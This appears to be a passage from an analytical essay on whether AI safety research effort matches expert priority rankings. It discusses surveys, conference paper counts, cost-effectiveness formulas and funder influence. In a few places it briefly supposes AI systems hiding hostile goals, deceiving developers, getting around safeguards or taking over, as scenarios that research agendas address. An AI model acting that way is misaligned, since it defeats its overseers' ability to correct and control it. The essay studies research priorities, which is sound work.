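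The number of evaluation papers is probably the most misleading figure in the table, because it covers only tests for dangerous capabilities at three conferences. Arb Research's review of a single year lists 69 papers on five kinds of evaluation, which is more than the three conferences accepted in eight years. A wider search would also find more interpretability papers, so we can't tell how much of the twelvefold gap would remain.

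The apparent neglect of multi-agent safety is harder to dismiss, but it depends on what counts as multi-agent safety. O'Brien and colleagues put two related areas, on designing incentives and rules for groups of AI agents, in a different category, and these ranked only 56th and 64th. At most seven people rated each of the areas involved.

Research with the same name can also have different purposes. In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas by how much they could help prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems to interact, only two out of ten. He expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, and worried that machines which cooperate well could gradually displace people. Counting every paper with "multi-agent" in its title as safety work would include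 some that Critch thought might increase the risk.

Interpretability has the opposite problem, because the conference count has one category for it while the specialists rated seven separate topics. Nobody appears to have sorted the 657 papers by topic. They fit the 2025 ranking fairly well if most of them test whether interpretability methods are reliable (13th), but badly if most analyse features and circuits (60th).

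### What a valid comparison needs

Even with matching categories, a ranking and a head count couldn't show that effort is badly allocated. For that, one needs to know how much good extra work on each agenda would do:

value of extra work on an agenda = sum over all scenarios of (probability of the scenario × share of that probability the extra work would remove)

The scenarios must not overlap, or the same catastrophe counts twice.

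Suppose two donors, Mei and Omar, agree that there is an 8% chance of AI systems taking over and a 4% chance of people seizing permanent power with AI. Each has $10 million to spend on either interpretability or legal limits on who can command powerful AI systems. Mei thinks interpretability researchers are close to being able to find hidden goals in a model, including a secret loyalty to its maker. Omar thinks that his money wouldn't change whether the many people already working on interpretability succeed, and that few people are working on the legal limits.

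| Donor and agenda | Share of AI takeover risk removed | Share of human takeover risk removed | Total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei, interpretability | 2% | 1% | 0.20 points |
| Mei, legal limits | 0.5% | 2% | 0.12 points |
| Omar, interpretability | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.06 points |
| Omar, legal limits | 1% | 4% | 0.24 points |

The first total, for example, is:

8% × 2% + 4% × 1% = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 percentage points

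Mei should fund interpretability and Omar should fund the legal limits, even though they would give the same answers in a survey of scenario probabilities. Better estimates of those probabilities might not help. Mei would change her mind only if she came to think human takeover was more than one and a half times as likely as AI takeover. No change in the probabilities would change Omar's mind, because he expects the legal limits to reduce both dangers more than interpretability would.

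The surveys provide probabilities for catastrophe and its scenarios. O'Brien and colleagues' tractability question comes closest to measuring the share of risk that extra work would remove, but it was about progress instead of risk reduction and didn't distinguish between scenarios. The 2026 summit's question about resources called for an overall judgement, without separate estimates of the probability of each scenario and the share of risk that extra work would remove.

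O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless conclude that evaluations of dangerous capabilities are "still undercapitalized relative to [their] importance", although their survey did not measure current spending. They cite as evidence that five of the 31 respondents who favoured this work named a lack of funding for top talent as the main obstacle. The high tractability scores are better evidence, since they suggest more money would be useful.

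If the raters knew roughly how much work was going on in each area, those scores already partly reflect how crowded it is. Giving small areas an extra bonus would then count their neglect twice.

If a donor always gives the next dollar to the area where it does the most good, an extra dollar will eventually do the same amount of good in every area. Specialists asked about extra money should then rate all areas the same, even if one has 50 times as many staff as another. A poor match between ratings of extra money and the size of each area is therefore not evidence that the allocation is wrong.

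Critch avoided this confusion by scoring helpfulness and neglect separately, with neglect scores for 2015, 2020 and 2030. He gave interpretability eight out of ten for helpfulness and expected its neglect to fall from six in 2020 to two in 2030. Multiplying the two scores ranks interpretability second of the ten areas in 2020 and joint fifth in 2030, though its helpfulness score is the same. The scores are one person's opinion, but his forecast of where people would work looks accurate so far. Interpretability has become the largest area at the conferences, and agent foundations, which he expected to stay neglected, is still very small.

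### What a reader inferred from the scenario weights

In March 2023 Maxime Riché, a reader of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, tried to derive priorities from its results. Riché matched each scenario with a field that would make it less likely, then compared the fields by the weights of their scenarios. By this method, work on cooperation was half as important as work on the hard version of the alignment problem, and partial solutions to alignment were as important as full ones. Riché later asked whether the survey implied that alignment, governance, cooperation and preventing misuse were all within a factor of ten of one another in importance.

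Sam Clarke, one of the survey's authors, doubted that the results could support such conclusions because the respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and fields did not correspond one to one with scenarios. For example, Clarke expected certain kinds of better cooperation to make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

We can see how much this matters by giving the three misalignment scenarios a combined weight of 50% and war a weight of 15%, roughly as in the survey. If alignment work affects only misalignment, cooperation work affects only war, and each removes the same share of its own risk, cooperation is 30% as valuable as alignment:

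15 ÷ 50 = 0.30

Now suppose that cooperation work also removes a quarter as much of the misalignment risk as alignment work does:

(15 + 0.25 × 50) ÷ 50 = 0.55

Clarke's objection to the method is correct, but Clarke's example makes cooperation look more important, which supports Riché's conclusion. Other links could favour alignment. For instance, reliable AI systems might make an accidental war less likely.

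Riché replied that uncertainty was a reason to spread money across several kinds of work, and that the survey should still be used unless someone had better information. That is fair, but the survey doesn't show how to divide the money, because Riché compared only importance and deliberately left out how hard each problem is and how many people already work on it. If four fields are within a factor of ten of each other in importance, differences in difficulty or in the number of people working on them could easily put any of them first.

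Clarke thought comparing specific plans would be much more useful than comparing whole fields. Riché agreed that this was better but pointed out that broad comparisons took far less work.

Even with narrower categories, one field can still affect several scenarios. An example is "unlearning", which means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model. It could stop a model from helping a terrorist make a virus and could also remove the model's knowledge of its own safety controls. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 people work on unlearning, and there is no sensible way to divide them between misuse and misalignment.

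The same agenda can also be useful in one scenario and nearly worthless in another. One example is improving models by repeatedly correcting what they produce. One assumption that Arb Research lists behind this work is that models will find it hard to deceive their developers without practice. Someone who expects a system to hide hostile goals should think that these corrections do little to stop it from taking over, but might still value them as a way to prevent the scenario in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals. Control research instead assumes that the system is already trying to get around its safeguards.

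Agendas can also depend on one another. Critch thought technical research could help most by showing that AI companies could meet future legal demands, because a company can't easily dismiss a rule as impossible once a method for meeting it exists. Such research prevents a catastrophe only if someone makes the demand. A donor who estimates the value of research and advocacy separately and adds the two will miss this dependence.

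### A ranking that includes existing work

The ranking of AI security projects by Gekker and colleagues comes closer to a valid comparison than the other surveys, because it includes a count of what people are already doing:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort required × (number of existing efforts + 1))

Fourteen experts rated how important each project was. Seven others estimated how much effort each would take, counting organisational difficulty as well as money. Two researchers then searched public sources for existing work large enough to make substantial progress. The formula divides a project's value equally among all the efforts working on it, so a new effort gets all of the value if nobody else is working on the problem and a tenth if nine others are.

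Among the 20 projects with published scores, importance varied about fivefold, but cost-effectiveness varied more than a hundredfold. Secure hardware for running models (confidential computing) scored 42.73 for importance and 0.02 for cost-effectiveness, while a shared library of security guidance scored 8.75 and 2.29. Only two projects made the top ten on both lists, one of them only because the team had merged two overlapping projects ranked above it. The importance ranking was therefore a poor guide to the cost-effectiveness ranking, even though importance was part of the cost-effectiveness formula.

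Giving each effort an equal share is a crude way to measure neglect. Under this measure, a company project large enough to count reduces the value of new work as much as a government programme ten times its size. The count may also miss secret work. Research teams don't necessarily divide a fixed amount of value, either. A tenth team may add nothing if the first nine succeed, or it may find the answer when they don't.

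Gekker and colleagues converted the five possible importance ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, based on the descriptions the raters saw. This makes the top rating worth ten times the next one, which fits the descriptions better than treating it as one step higher. But it also gives each rater a lot of influence. The top-ranked project was a national deterrence strategy. If one of the raters who gave it the highest rating had chosen the next one down, it would have lost at least 6.4 points and fallen to fifth place or lower.

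### Researchers rate what they already do

When ratings do match effort, it may be because the people giving the ratings are also the ones doing the work. A field might have two equally promising areas, with 80 researchers in one and 20 in the other. If everyone rates their own area 5 and the other 3, the larger area averages 4.6 and the smaller one 3.4. The ranking then matches the staff numbers but doesn't show which area deserves more work.

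The 2024 survey was vulnerable to this problem because it asked alignment researchers in general about all the directions. At least ten of the organisations its respondents worked for are also in the staff count, including Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research. Berg and colleagues also took their list of directions from an earlier edition of Arb Research's guide to work already under way, so an idea that nobody was pursuing could not rank first.

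In the imaginary field, O'Brien and colleagues' method would give each area a 5, whatever its size, because people rated only areas they knew. This may partly explain why the 2024 ranking resembles the staff count more closely than the 2025 ranking does.

Theory has so few researchers that it would have done badly in 2024 even if everyone had favoured their own area. But specialists in the subject also gave it low scores in 2025, so its small size can't fully explain its poor results.

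A match can also arise because researchers move into the areas they judge best. The match is then a good sign, because their ratings and their jobs reflect the same considered opinion. The published rankings would look the same whether or not this was the cause.

Commercial interests can have a similar effect. One co-author of the study by Gekker and colleagues helped found a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the group disclosed that several of its recommendations on agents could expand the market for such tools. The experts' scores determined which projects made the list, but individual authors wrote the detailed proposals.

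### Jobs and grants follow more than opinion

Effort may also not match researchers' opinions because someone else pays for the work. Most of the AI industry funds work on correcting models' behaviour, which a company needs to sell a chatbot, whatever its staff think about existential risk. Critch rated the helpfulness of research on keeping AI systems reliable in changing conditions at only one out of ten, but he thought it unlikely ever to be neglected, because companies need reliable systems to sell AI products.

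Companies may have less reason to fund work that could bring them bad news. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer can have an incentive to understate what its models can do, in order to meet regulatory standards. Companies could therefore underfund the search for hidden dangerous abilities even if all their safety researchers considered it a priority.

Outside the companies, a few funders have a large influence. Of the safety papers at the three conferences, 120 credit Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), while ten credit the next most often credited philanthropic funder. Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million on 21 kinds of research through one call for proposals that closed in April 2025, and a call like this can change what dozens of people work on even if their beliefs stay the same.

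Researchers do have some freedom, though. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that he very rarely gets to decide what anybody works on, because researchers work on what they want to. If that is typical, the work done inside the companies reflects staff opinion more than you would expect from an organisation chart.

### Different people and different years

The specialists in the 2025 survey answered between December 2024 and March 2025, and the ranking came out in May 2025. A quarter of the conference papers (585 of 2,328) date from 2024 or earlier, so they can't show that researchers ignored the ranking. Many of the later papers must also have been under way before it came out.

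The survey and the paper count also cover different people. About half of the specialists who described their jobs were academics, but O'Brien and colleagues chose most of the people they invited because they had worked on problems in their list of safety and security problems. Most of the conference papers have no known link to a safety organisation or funder, and some of the researchers who wrote them may never have considered which research would do most to prevent a catastrophe. The gap between the 2025 ranking and the papers may therefore show only that the 53 specialists had different aims from the researchers who wrote the more than 2,000 papers.
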